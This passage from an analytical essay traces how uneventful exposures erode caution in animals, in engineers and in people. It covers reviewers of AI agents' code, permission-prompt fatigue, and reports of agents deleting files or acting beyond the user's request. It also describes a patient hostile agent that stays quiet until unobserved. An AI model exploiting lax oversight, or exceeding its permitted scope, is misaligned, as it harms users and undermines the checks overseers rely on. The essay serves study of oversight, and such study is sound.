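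*q*(1 − *h*)ⁿ / (*q*(1 − *h*)ⁿ + 1 − *q*)

The table gives the result when *q* starts at 10%.

| Strike rate if hazardous | After 10 quiet exposures | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 3.9% | under 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| 0.01% | 10.0% | 9.9% | 9.1% |

The same numbers recur along the diagonals because the result depends almost entirely on *n* × *h*, the average number of times a hazardous thing would have struck by then. One hundred quiet exposures practically rule out a hazard that strikes one time in ten, but they barely reduce the suspicion of one that strikes one time in 1,000.

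When the strike rate could be either high or low, a run of uneventful exposures also lowers the probability of a frequent hazard more than that of a rare one. Suppose something has a 90% chance of being harmless, a 5% chance of being a hazard that strikes on average once in 100 exposures, and a 5% chance of being one that strikes on average once in 1,000. After 1,000 uneventful exposures, the chance that it is hazardous has fallen from 10% to about 2%, and almost all of that 2% is the chance that it is the rarer hazard.

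A single strike should quickly change the animal's estimate of the danger. If harmless things never strike, one strike proves that the thing is hazardous, however long the quiet run before it. In the example with two possible strike rates, an animal should put the chance of harm next time at 0.024% after 100 quiet exposures. One strike should raise that to 0.82%, about 35 times higher and well above the one in 1,000 at which keeping away becomes worthwhile. Latent inhibition has nearly the opposite effect, since a longer quiet run usually makes animals slower to learn from the first strikes.

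Latent inhibition can still be reasonable, because the calculation assumes that the animal knows what hurt it. When several species are near an attack, as in the pond, a familiar neighbour's long record without attacks is a good reason to suspect one of the others. That reason doesn't justify slow learning when the familiar thing is the only plausible cause.

The risk on the next exposure can also be tiny while the lifetime risk is substantial. After 100 quiet exposures to something with a 10% prior chance of being hazardous, and a 0.1% chance of causing harm per exposure if it is, the chance of harm next time is only 0.009%. Over the next 10,000 exposures, the chance of harm at least once is 9.1%, because a hazardous thing would almost certainly cause harm by then. Russell made the general point that a law is always less probable than its next instance. A run of safe exposures can therefore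 leave someone nearly certain that the thing will not hurt them today, without adding much support for the claim that it never will.

### Failure-free hours

Engineers face the same problem when they have to show that software almost never fails. The main example in Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) is the rule that civil airliners must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. This requirement is less extreme than it looks, because at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

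Suppose an assessor has tested a program for *T* hours without a failure. We assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown average rate, and that the assessor initially considered every rate equally plausible. Each failure-free hour shifts the assessor's belief towards lower rates. Averaging over the rates, weighted by how plausible each now is, gives a *T*/(*T* + *t*) chance of surviving a further *t* hours. When *t* equals *T*, this is one half, so the program has an even chance of running for another *T* hours without a failure.

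After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another ten without failing is 99%. The chance is 50% for another 1,000 hours and 10% for another 9,000. For a 50% chance of a billion more hours without failure, an assessor would first have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that this starting belief is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about how a program was made, so they worked backwards from a target. Suppose the program must have a 50% chance of surviving a million hours after testers have run it for 1,000 hours without failure. One starting belief that just meets this requirement gave the program a 45.8% chance before any testing, and another gave it 49.9%. The testing therefore added little, and an assessor can end up confident in such a program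 only by starting out almost as confident.

Experience with similar products could justify a strong prior belief that a new one is reliable, but a short run of successes provides only limited support. If a development method has produced ten ultra-reliable programs out of ten, Laplace's rule implies that an assessor with no other information should give it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding again. The remaining 1 in 12 chance that the next program falls short is very large compared with a target failure rate of one in a billion per hour.

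Testing and repair also become less productive over time, because frequent faults appear first. In test data from a command and control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. The programs still had many faults, nearly all so rare that an ordinary user would never encounter them.

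Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, but longer tests give an assessor more reason to worry that the testing equipment might miss a failure. They also denied setting a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate, because the limit varies with the system, the evidence and the money available for testing.

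### Assuming the worst consistent with the evidence

An assessor's answer depends heavily on their starting belief, which few people can fully justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few probabilities that the evidence supports, then calculates which of the starting beliefs consistent with them gives the worst forecast.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, used the method for an underwater vehicle that turns valves. The vehicle sometimes enters muddy water, where it cannot see well and might suffer a catastrophic failure. Suppose an assessor can defend only one statement, that there is a probability 1 − *q* that the failure cannot happen at all. After *n* exposures without one, the chance of a failure on the next exposure is then at most

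*q* / ((1 − *q*)(*n* + 1)) × (1 − 1/(*n* + 1))ⁿ

The last factor is about 0.37 for any large *n*, so the bound is roughly 0.37/*n* times the odds that the hazard is real. With *q* at 10% and 100 exposures, it is 0.041%. The strike rate that makes the next exposure riskiest is about 1/*n*, or 1% here, because a more frequent hazard would probably have struck already and a rarer one adds less risk.

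In their simulation, the researchers set the true failure probability at 1 in 100,000. Starting from 90% confidence that no failure was possible, the method gave a bound of 3.2 in 100,000, about three times the true value, erring high as a cautious method should. But the bound depends heavily on the starting confidence. If the assessor could justify only 50%, the bound would be nine times higher, and no number of exposures can show which confidence level is right.

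Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compared an ordinary starting belief with the worst one that shares its main features. They considered software that acts only on demand, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The goal was to show, with about 99% confidence, that the software would handle its next 46 demands without failure. Under Laplace's assumption that all failure rates are equally likely, this requires 4,602 earlier demands without a failure.

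They then kept only three probabilities from that assumption. The failure rate has a one in a million chance of being below one in a million, a 0.000099 chance of being between that and one in 10,000, and a 0.9999 chance of being higher. Any starting belief that matches these three is allowed. Under the worst one, the software needs 46,861 demands without a failure, about ten times as many as under the original assumption.

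The gap arises because Laplace's assumption spreads the 0.9999 evenly over rates up to 100%, and a few dozen clean demands rule out most of those. Solving the researchers' equations for this case shows that the worst starting belief puts all of the 0.9999 at a failure rate of about one in 4,200. That rate is high enough to make a failure in 46 future demands a concern, but low enough to remain plausible after a long clean run. After all 46,861 demands, an assessor who starts with this belief still thinks it about 89% likely that the rate is one in 4,200. The claim passes only because the risk of a failure in 46 demands at that rate is about 1%.

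A single failure makes the claim much harder to establish, raising the total number of demands needed to 9,229 under Laplace's assumption and to 52,320 under the worst one. If the boundary between the two upper ranges were above about 2.2 in 10,000, instead of one in 10,000, no number of later successes could establish the claim after one failure, because the worst belief consistent with the assessor's statements would still put the failure rate at that boundary.

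Salako and Muhammad stress that the most conservative starting belief depends on the question asked, so the worst one for the next exposure differs from the worst one for the next thousand. Their results also rest on the strong assumption that each exposure is an independent trial with the same chance of failure, and they cite earlier work showing that small departures from it can matter a great deal. The method therefore guards against a poorly chosen starting belief but does not test whether the exposures counted meet that assumption.

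### How a safe record misleads

The exposures an animal remembers may not be independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a cat has a 10% chance each week of hunting near a rat's alley, and each visit the rat makes during a week when the cat is there has a 5% chance of ending in an attack. The average risk is 0.5% per visit. If visits were independent, a rat that came ten times a day would have a 25% chance of getting through four weeks without an attack. Its actual chance is 66%, because the cat is either there or absent for a whole week, so the rat's 280 visits sample the cat's movements only four times.

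Some exposures carry no information because the hazard could not have struck, as when the minnows watched a trout in the next tank. If only one exposure in ten is a real opportunity for harm, 300 uneventful exposures amount to 30, and the upper bound on the strike rate at those opportunities is about 10% instead of 1%. Littlewood and Strigini apply the same reasoning to aircraft. Flight control failures that affect safety are most likely at take-off and landing, so it may be sensible to set the requirement per flight rather than per hour, which would give credit for long periods of smooth cruising. They also warn that a program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, so test cases have to resemble the inputs the program will receive in use.

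Context specificity gives an animal some protection, because caution lost in a safe setting can return in a different one. This works only when the animal can perceive the difference between safe and dangerous settings, and a trout behind glass may look to its prey much like a trout in open water.

Harm can also be delayed. If a poison takes 100 days to cause symptoms and an animal eats a little every day, then after 300 days it has evidence about only the first 200 meals, and the upper bound is 1.5% instead of 1%. The correction is modest because the delay is shorter than the record, but if the delay were longer, a clean run would provide no evidence about the poison's risk.

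Unseen harm weakens the inference more, because further exposures do not reveal it. An observer who notices one strike in four has to treat 300 quiet exposures as 75, which puts the bound at 4%. If the observer notices none, the record will be perfect whatever the strike rate. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar problem in their vehicle, whose sensors may miss muddy water. The vehicle then treats the water as clear and moves at the wrong speed, and anyone using its log would count muddy-water exposures as clear-water ones. They suggest checking the data against earlier expectations, since a vehicle that never seems to enter muddy water and never finds a valve differs from those expectations on several measures at once.

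The chicken's record misled it because the strike rate changed. The man had almost no reason to kill the chicken until it was fat, so the feedings that reassured it also brought its death nearer. The formulas above don't apply to such a hazard because they all assume a constant rate.

Hazards can also arrive in a place that used to be safe. Suppose that on each visit there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a predator has moved in since the last visit, and that once there it stays and strikes on 1% of visits. After a long enough quiet run, an animal that allows for this will put the chance that a predator is present at about 9.9%, and more quiet visits won't lower it. Each quiet visit is evidence against a predator that was already there, but a new one may have arrived since the last visit, and at 9.9% the two effects balance. If the place could not change, 100 quiet visits would lower the same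 animal's estimate from 10% to 3.9%. In a changing environment, old exposures become less informative, so the animal needs new ones to keep its estimate from rising.

A hostile agent that waits for its moment is even harder to detect from uneventful exposures. If it would have stayed quiet during these exposures anyway, a quiet run is as likely with an attacker as with a harmless neighbour. In the mixture formula, (1 − *h*)ⁿ becomes 1, and the probability of danger stays at *q* after any number of exposures. A long quiet run can even prompt the attack if the agent is waiting for its target to relax. To tell a patient attacker from a harmless neighbour, the target needs evidence that would differ between them, such as how each behaves when it believes nobody is watching.

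Survivorship distorts a record of exposures when an observer sees only the animals that are still alive. If 1,000 animals each meet a hazard up to 300 times, with a one in 1,000 chance of death each time, about 741 will survive, all with spotless records. Those records look the same as they would if the hazard were harmless. The 259 missing animals are strong evidence of danger, but an observer has to know how many animals there were at the start to notice that they are gone.

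Engineers can create the same distortion on purpose. Zhao and colleagues point out that a robot that fails catastrophically usually goes back for redesign, and the designers then treat its old data as obsolete, so the remaining data show no failures. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work that argues for the more cautious course of keeping the failure and assuming that the repair changed nothing. With the 46-demand claim and Laplace's assumption, a tester who discards the record after a fix would require 4,602 failure-free demands. A tester who keeps the failure and the earlier successes would require 9,229 in total, so if the failure came early, the repaired software has to run for about twice as long.

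### When avoidance stops the evidence

All of these problems make a thing look safer than it is. An animal can also go on treating a harmless thing as dangerous, and its caution may then prevent it from learning that the thing is harmless. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards will not sit on a cold one either. Other writers had treated aversion to risk and resistance to change as traits of people, organisations and cultures. Denrell and March explored the alternative that learning from experience can produce them.

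The effect occurs because an animal goes back to something it overrates and discovers its mistake, but stays away from something it underrates, so that error lasts.

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that a learner can form biased beliefs just by sampling less of what it dislikes, even if it doesn't avoid it completely. In his example, an option pays zero on average, and its payoffs typically vary by about one unit (a standard deviation of 1). A learner tries it twice. If the average of those two payoffs is positive, it tries the option ten more times, and otherwise only once more. It then averages all the payoffs.

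If a learner's first two payoffs average +1 and the next ten average about zero, the final average is about 0.17. If the first two average −1 and only one more payoff follows, also about zero on average, the final average is about −0.67. Good and bad starts are equally common, but fewer later payoffs offset the bad ones. Across all learners, the final average is therefore −0.141 instead of zero, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative one. The bias grows with the variability of the payoffs, and it reverses if learners take more samples after a bad start than after a good one.

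More careful reasoning only partly solves the problem. A Bayesian learner, who accounts for sample size, is unbiased on average. But when payoffs and starting beliefs both follow bell curves and better impressions lead to more sampling, more than half of such learners end up with an estimate that is too low. Learners who start with a poor impression gather little evidence and stay near it, while those who start with a good one gather plenty, and some of them change their minds. The average is still unbiased because the smaller group that remains optimistic overestimates by a larger amount.

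Denrell's example has symmetrical payoffs, while a rare hazard is lopsided, with many quiet exposures and an occasional disaster. Most animals that meet a rare hazard a few times will see no strike and judge it too safe. With a strike rate of 1%, about 90% of animals will get through their first ten exposures unharmed. The other 10% will have seen at least one strike in ten, ten times the true rate or more. If those animals keep away from then on, their estimate stays there for life. A population can therefore contain a large group that is too relaxed and a small group that is permanently too afraid, and only the relaxed group will keep getting evidence. (How people in particular judge rare events from their own experience is a subject in itself.)

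An animal can get stuck avoiding a food that has never hurt it. Suppose a new kind of berry has a 10% chance of being poisonous, and that a poisonous kind makes an animal ill 5% of the times it is eaten. The illness is as bad as missing 1,000 meals. For any single meal, the expected loss from eating the berry is five meals and the gain is one, so the animal should refuse. But if it refuses every time, it will never learn whether the berry is poisonous, and it will still be refusing years later, even though there is a 90% chance that the berry is harmless.

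The calculation changes if the animal expects to meet the berry 10,000 times and can stop as soon as it falls ill. If the berry is harmless, the animal gains 10,000 meals. If the berry is poisonous, it eats about 20 times before falling ill, for a net loss of roughly 980 meals. Weighted by probability, the average gain is about 8,900 meals. Trying the berry is worthwhile on average whenever the animal expects to meet it more than about 110 times. This holds only if the animal survives the illness and recognises its cause. If the first illness kills it, no later meals can make up for the loss, and the case for experimenting is much weaker.

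Animals can sometimes gather evidence about an object without touching it. In the model by Sherratt and colleagues, for example, an observer watches an unfamiliar object before approaching it. Alarm cues from injured neighbours also provide evidence, but only of danger, so they can correct animals that are too relaxed but not those that are needlessly frightened. Watching from a distance is limited too, because a snake has no chance to bite an animal five metres away. An observer that never comes closer can have thousands of uneventful exposures without learning what would happen within reach.

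## How people lower their guard after uneventful experience

People judge many hazards by their own uneventful exposures, even when they could read the odds. Parents who look up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough can learn that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after it. A doctor who has vaccinated 500 children has about a 96% chance of never having seen such a seizure. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues used this vaccine in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004) to illustrate why doctors and patients may disagree about a risk even when they have equivalent information.

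### Rare losses in decisions from experience

Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students a series of choices between two gambles. Half of the students read the payoffs and probabilities, which psychologists call making "decisions from description". The other half made "decisions from experience". They saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each gamble, and each click drew a random outcome from that gamble. They could click as often as they liked, for free, before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

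One problem offered a choice between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32 points. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so the sure loss is slightly better. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the sure loss, compared with 28% of those who had sampled. When the choice was between a sure gain of 3 points and a 10% chance of winning 32, the samplers gambled less often than the students who read the odds, 20% compared with 48%. A greater taste for risk therefore can't explain both results. In both problems, the samplers chose as if the 10% outcome were rarer than it was.

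Much of this drop in caution comes from small samples. The students typically clicked 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button, and someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Across all the problems, 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. When the rare outcome was bad, 92% of the students who had seen it less often than that chose the gamble that contained it, compared with 50% of the others.

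Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that small samples explain the effect "almost entirely". They reanalysed the original data using the frequencies each student had actually seen. Most choices then fitted prospect theory, the standard account of decisions from description, in which people give rare outcomes too much weight. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates were close to what the students had seen, typically off by six percentage points. This suggests that the students were misled by their samples, which they had judged accurately.

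Small samples cannot fully explain why people lower their guard, because they do so even when they already know the odds. In later experiments on repeated choice, people read a description of two options, a sure loss of 1 or a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. At first they tended to prefer the sure loss, but after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, they switched to the gamble. At those odds, there is an 81% chance of four rounds without a loss, so such a run should not have changed anyone's mind. A written warning about a rare danger may therefore persuade people only until they have had a few uneventful exposures.

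### Habituation to security warnings

Computer users pay less attention over time to repeated warnings about dangers that rarely materialise. Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance, Brock Kirwan and colleagues measured this by scanning people's brains as they viewed security warnings. They reported in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015) that activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further exposures.

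A drop in brain activity does not by itself show that people disregard a warning, since the brain responds less to most repeated images. The researchers therefore ran two longer experiments, reported in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). In one, they combined brain scans with eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined over the week but recovered at least partly between days, like the spontaneous recovery seen in animals. In the other, people installed apps on their phones over three weeks and heeded the permission warnings less and less.

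Changing a warning's appearance helped in both experiments. Attention to the changing warnings fell much less, and people who saw them in the field were still heeding them at a high rate after three weeks. Sokolov's theory of habituation predicts this, because a new look does not match the stored model. However, three weeks is short compared with years of phone use, and animals habituate to dishabituating stimuli too. A new look also draws attention back to false alarms as well as true ones, so it is most useful when the warnings are usually right.

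### The Challenger O-rings

People can also lower their guard while paying close attention to the hazard. The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because a joint in one of its booster rockets leaked hot gas. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint, and the design did not allow for any damage to them. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how engineers and managers came to accept damage anyway, a process she called the normalisation of deviance.

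Each space shuttle flight that survived O-ring damage made a higher level of damage look normal. Engineers first found an O-ring eroded by hot gas after the second flight, in 1981. They investigated, judged that the ring could tolerate the erosion, and kept flying. When erosion appeared again, it no longer surprised them. On one flight, gas eroded a ring to a depth of about a third of its radius. A test had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. In 1985, gas got past the first ring in some joints, and the engineers came to rely on the second ring as a backup. After the first ring in one joint failed completely and the second eroded, NASA formally restricted launches, then waived the restriction for each later flight.

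Vaughan argues that few of these people were breaking rules. They reported the damage, analysed it and followed the procedures for accepting a risk. This differs from habituation, because everyone still noticed the erosion, but the standard for how much was acceptable shifted. The shift resembles what happened to the rats that heard a noise grow louder in small steps. The presidential commission that investigated the accident gave more weight to schedule pressure and poor communication, and we cannot tell from a single history how much each cause contributed.

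The flights were not uneventful either, and counting safe landings left out both the O-ring damage and the conditions that made it worse. Eroded rings were evidence that hot gas was reaching a place it should never have reached, and the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected to treating them as evidence of safety. All four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the warmer ones. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the forecast cold, but its managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice.

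### Reviewers of code written by AI agents

AI coding agents write and change code largely on their own, and software teams now rely on people to check their work. An agent submits its change as a pull request, and a human reviewer approves it, asks for changes or leaves comments. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether reviewers become less careful as they see more of these requests. The study used about seven months of public records from 2025 on GitHub, a code-sharing site. From 2,494 reviewers, it selected the 400 who had reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times, a total of 11,429 reviews.

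They split each reviewer's history at its midpoint and compared the two halves. Approval rose from 30.1% of early reviews to 36.8% of late ones. About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest did not change. The difference is larger between the first and last tenths of reviewers' histories:

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
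| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The number of comments per review therefore fell by 22%. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most.

Reviewers do not seem to have become more lenient with everyone, because their approval of human code fell. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests in the same repositories. In January, reviewers approved human code more often than agents' code, 37.8% of the time against 30.7%. By June, approval of human code had fallen to 29.1%, and reviewers approved agents' code about ten points more often. But this comparison pools reviewers month by month and does not track how each person treated both kinds of code. Approval of human code could also have fallen because developers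 began giving their routine changes to agents, leaving human pull requests that were harder to approve.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good, which would justify their trust. They may have been overworked, since the typical wait for a reviewer to respond to an agent's pull request grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Or they may have habituated, inspecting less because earlier inspections had found little. The researchers favour habituation, mainly because comments fell as approval rose. They argue that a reviewer with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as closely.

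The comments are weaker evidence than this suggests. A reviewer who reads a change carefully and finds nothing wrong has nothing to write, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. The time before a review does not show how long the reviewer spent inspecting the change either, because it includes the time the pull request spent waiting.

The study's other checks do not settle the cause either. The agents' pull requests stayed about the same size, so shorter changes do not explain the rise in approvals, but the code could still have been better written. Yu and colleagues also found that approval tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date. However, experience and date advance together for any one reviewer, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, which is little data for separating the two effects. Approval clearly rose only for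 GitHub's Copilot, by 9.1 points. The estimates for three other agents were smaller or slightly negative, and too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

The study's main limitation is that it did not measure code quality. All four agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers say that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved. Comparing the number of bugs found after approval early and late in each reviewer's history would show whether more faults were getting through.

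Justified trust and habituation can also happen together. Suppose 10% of an agent's pull requests initially have a serious fault and a reviewer catches 80% of these, so 2% of all pull requests are faulty and get through. The agent then improves until only 5% are faulty, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only half of them. Now 2.5% of all pull requests are faulty and get through. If the reviewer had stayed as careful as before, the figure would have fallen to 1%.

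### Permission prompts that people approve by habit

Many coding agents ask their users for permission before they run a command or change a file. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 agent systems it surveyed. A single task can produce dozens of prompts, nearly all of them for harmless actions. Users become less careful as a result, which researchers call approval fatigue.

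According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not show carelessness. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%, and one who approves without reading will approve 100%. A more telling figure is that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they do object when a request seems worth considering. But plans are also more open to disagreement than single commands, which could explain some of the gap.

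Some users report becoming less careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. However, three-quarters of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so for unexpected requests. This selectivity resembles the stimulus specificity of habituation, and it protects users only if dangerous requests look different from routine ones. These figures are self-reports, and people who click through prompts may not notice how often they do it.

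Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including deleted personal documents and leaked passwords. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of permission prompts in a session. In another 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks ordinary whatever the script contains. These reports cannot show how often such harm happens, because people rarely post about sessions in which nothing went wrong.

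People also approve questionable actions before repetition has had much time to lower their caution. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The group that had to approve or refuse every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. Some of these approvals may reflect what people wanted. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but about a third also let it read private messages.

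Reducing the number of prompts did not make people more careful in Yan's study. Another group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. They mostly set the assistant to ask each time, and approved 66.8% of the out-of-scope requests they saw. The comparison between the groups is uneven, because people who had banned a kind of action never saw prompts for it. Even so, this group approved an average of 3.8 out-of-scope actions per person, compared with 2.8 in the group that saw every prompt. Fatigue from repetition is therefore only part of the problem with asking people for permission.

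### Whether scrutiny would still catch a fault

Someone with justified trust may spend less time on each check but still notice a serious fault, while someone who has habituated would let it through. Their approval records look the same until a fault occurs. Real faults may be too rare or too harmful to wait for, so experimenters plant faults to tell the two apart.

Anthropic had a research company test whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a dangerous command. During a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers who relaxed only as far as the evidence justified should still have refused such a command.

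The decline during the session fits habituation, although tiredness or boredom would also produce it. The decline explains only part of the failure, because the testers missed more than four in five of the commands even at the start. They may already have been in the habit of clicking through prompts, and they may have cared less than usual because they had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment. Anthropic published the result while promoting an automated check as a replacement for these prompts, so an independent replication would be useful. The check blocked 89% of the same commands, and that rate did not fall as sessions went on.

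Experienced users may keep more of their judgement than these testers did. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes another Anthropic analysis, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often, particularly during complex tasks. They may have shifted their attention from routine steps to those that looked wrong, which would be a sensible use of experience. To confirm this, researchers would have to plant faults in these users' sessions and count how many they stopped.

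## How familiarity lowers caution in artificial agents

Some engineers have built habituation into machines on purpose. *Detecting Novel Features of an Environment Using Habituation* (Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro, 2000) describes a "novelty filter" for a mobile robot at the University of Manchester. The filter gave a strong output for an unfamiliar sensor reading and a weaker one each time a similar reading came again. The researchers took the idea from animal habituation and used Stanley's equation to set how fast the output fell.

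### A robot that habituates to corridors

The robot had 16 sonar sensors that measured its distance from nearby surfaces. As it drove along a wall, the filter compared each set of readings with 100 stored patterns arranged in a 10 by 10 grid. It then moved the most similar pattern and its eight neighbours a quarter of the way towards the new readings. Over time, each pattern came to represent a type of surroundings, such as a bare wall or a doorway.

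Each pattern also had a link to a single output. The link started at a strength of 1 and weakened whenever the filter selected its pattern, down to a floor of about 0.05. The links of neighbouring patterns weakened too, but more slowly. The output was the strength of the selected pattern's link, so it was near 1 for a new kind of surroundings and near the floor for a familiar one. In this version, weakened links did not recover when they were not in use, so the filter never forgot anything.

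The robot repeatedly drove the same 10 metres of corridor, and the filter learned on every other run. The researchers added up the filter's output along each run, leaving out the floor. The total was 9.17 on the first run and 0.30 on the sixth, after three learning runs. The filter got used to plain wall within a short distance but took longer over doorways, which the robot passed less often and sensed from many angles. When the researchers opened a door, the total rose to 1.44, nearly all of it at the doorway. Two more learning runs brought it down to 0.01.

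They then moved the trained robot to other corridors. The filter's output totalled 3.38 in a similar corridor, where it was strongest at a door set deeper into the wall, and 9.68 in a wider corridor with a glass wall. A filter trained in a large open room gave a total of about 27 in both. Familiarity therefore carried over to the extent that the places resembled each other, much as the chicks' habituation to a sound did.

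The filter had no information about harm. If the open door had led to a stairwell, it would have become as familiar after two learning runs as a harmless one. The researchers proposed a use that partly avoids this problem. The robot would train in an area that people had inspected and found free of faults, then go through the rest of the building and mark whatever differed. Familiar things would then be those that resembled something a person had approved. This works only if the filter stops learning when the robot leaves the approved area, because otherwise faults would soon become familiar too.

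In a second version, unused links regained their strength. Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro report in *A Real-Time Novelty Detector For A Mobile Robot* that a fully habituated link recovered after about 280 readings, or 28 metres of driving. When the robot learned a corridor with a door open, the closed door gradually became novel again. This keeps rare events noticeable, which suits an inspection robot, but the robot would still habituate to a hazard it passes every few metres.

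The fixed grid was another weakness. Once all 100 patterns are in use, the filter has to match anything new to an old pattern, so it may treat it as familiar. The same group later developed a network that adds a pattern when no existing one fits. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) lists several other ways robot builders can now detect unfamiliar inputs. Some compare a new input with familiar ones using a network trained on other data, while others measure how badly a network reconstructs the input, estimate how probable it is, or compare the predictions of several models.

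### Visit counts, prediction errors and disagreement

The simplest way to measure novelty is to count how often the agent has been in a situation. Marsland and his colleagues considered putting a counter on each pattern but rejected the idea because it is biologically implausible and does not allow for forgetting. Counts are nevertheless common in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial which actions bring reward. A typical rule adds a bonus proportional to 1/√*n* for a situation the agent has visited *n* times, so a bonus of 1 on the first visit falls to 0.32 on the tenth and 0.1 on the hundredth.

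Counting works badly when no two situations are alike, as with camera images. An agent can instead learn to predict what will happen next and use the size of its error to measure novelty. If each exposure corrects 20% of the error, an initial error of 1 falls to 0.11 after ten exposures. But some things stay unpredictable. A television showing random static keeps producing large errors, so an agent that seeks out prediction error may never leave it. Rats behaved a little like this when they kept turning towards a light that was followed by food only half the time.

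Measuring disagreement between models avoids the problem with static. The designer trains several models on the same experience, each from a different random starting point, and measures how much their predictions differ. If two models start with predictions of 0 and 1, and each exposure moves both 20% of the remaining distance towards the outcome, the gap between them is also 0.11 after ten exposures. With static, all the models learn that the next image is random, so they agree.

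Seo and colleagues compute disagreement by subtracting the average uncertainty of the models' individual forecasts from the uncertainty of their combined forecast. Suppose every model gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. The combined forecast is also 50%, so the disagreement is zero. If half the models give heads a 100% chance and half give it 0%, the combined forecast is still 50%, but the individual forecasts have no uncertainty, so all the uncertainty counts as disagreement. The uncertainty comes from the coin's randomness in the first case and from the models' lack of information about the coin in the second.

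A designer can use any of these signals to attract an agent or to hold it back. In Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro's *Novelty Detection for Robot Neotaxis*, a robot with four light sensors turned towards whichever light was newest. It turned to a steady light, then to a slowly flashing one, then to one that flashed faster. When the researchers switched off the steady light, the robot turned back to where that light had been, but only if its novelty filter could forget. A cautious robot could use the filter's output to slow down or back away.

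An agent that adds a novelty signal to its reward explores, and one that subtracts it keeps to what it knows. Seo and colleagues use disagreement to keep a robot away from unfamiliar situations, and suggest that later work could use it to reward exploring them. In both cases the signal fades with exposure, so the exploring agent becomes less drawn to a situation and the cautious agent becomes less wary of it.

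### Stopping a robot in unfamiliar situations

Seo and colleagues built their system around a world model, a network that learns from recordings to predict the results of a robot's actions. A second program, the safety filter, checks each action before the robot takes it and substitutes a safer one if it predicts that the action would make failure unavoidable.

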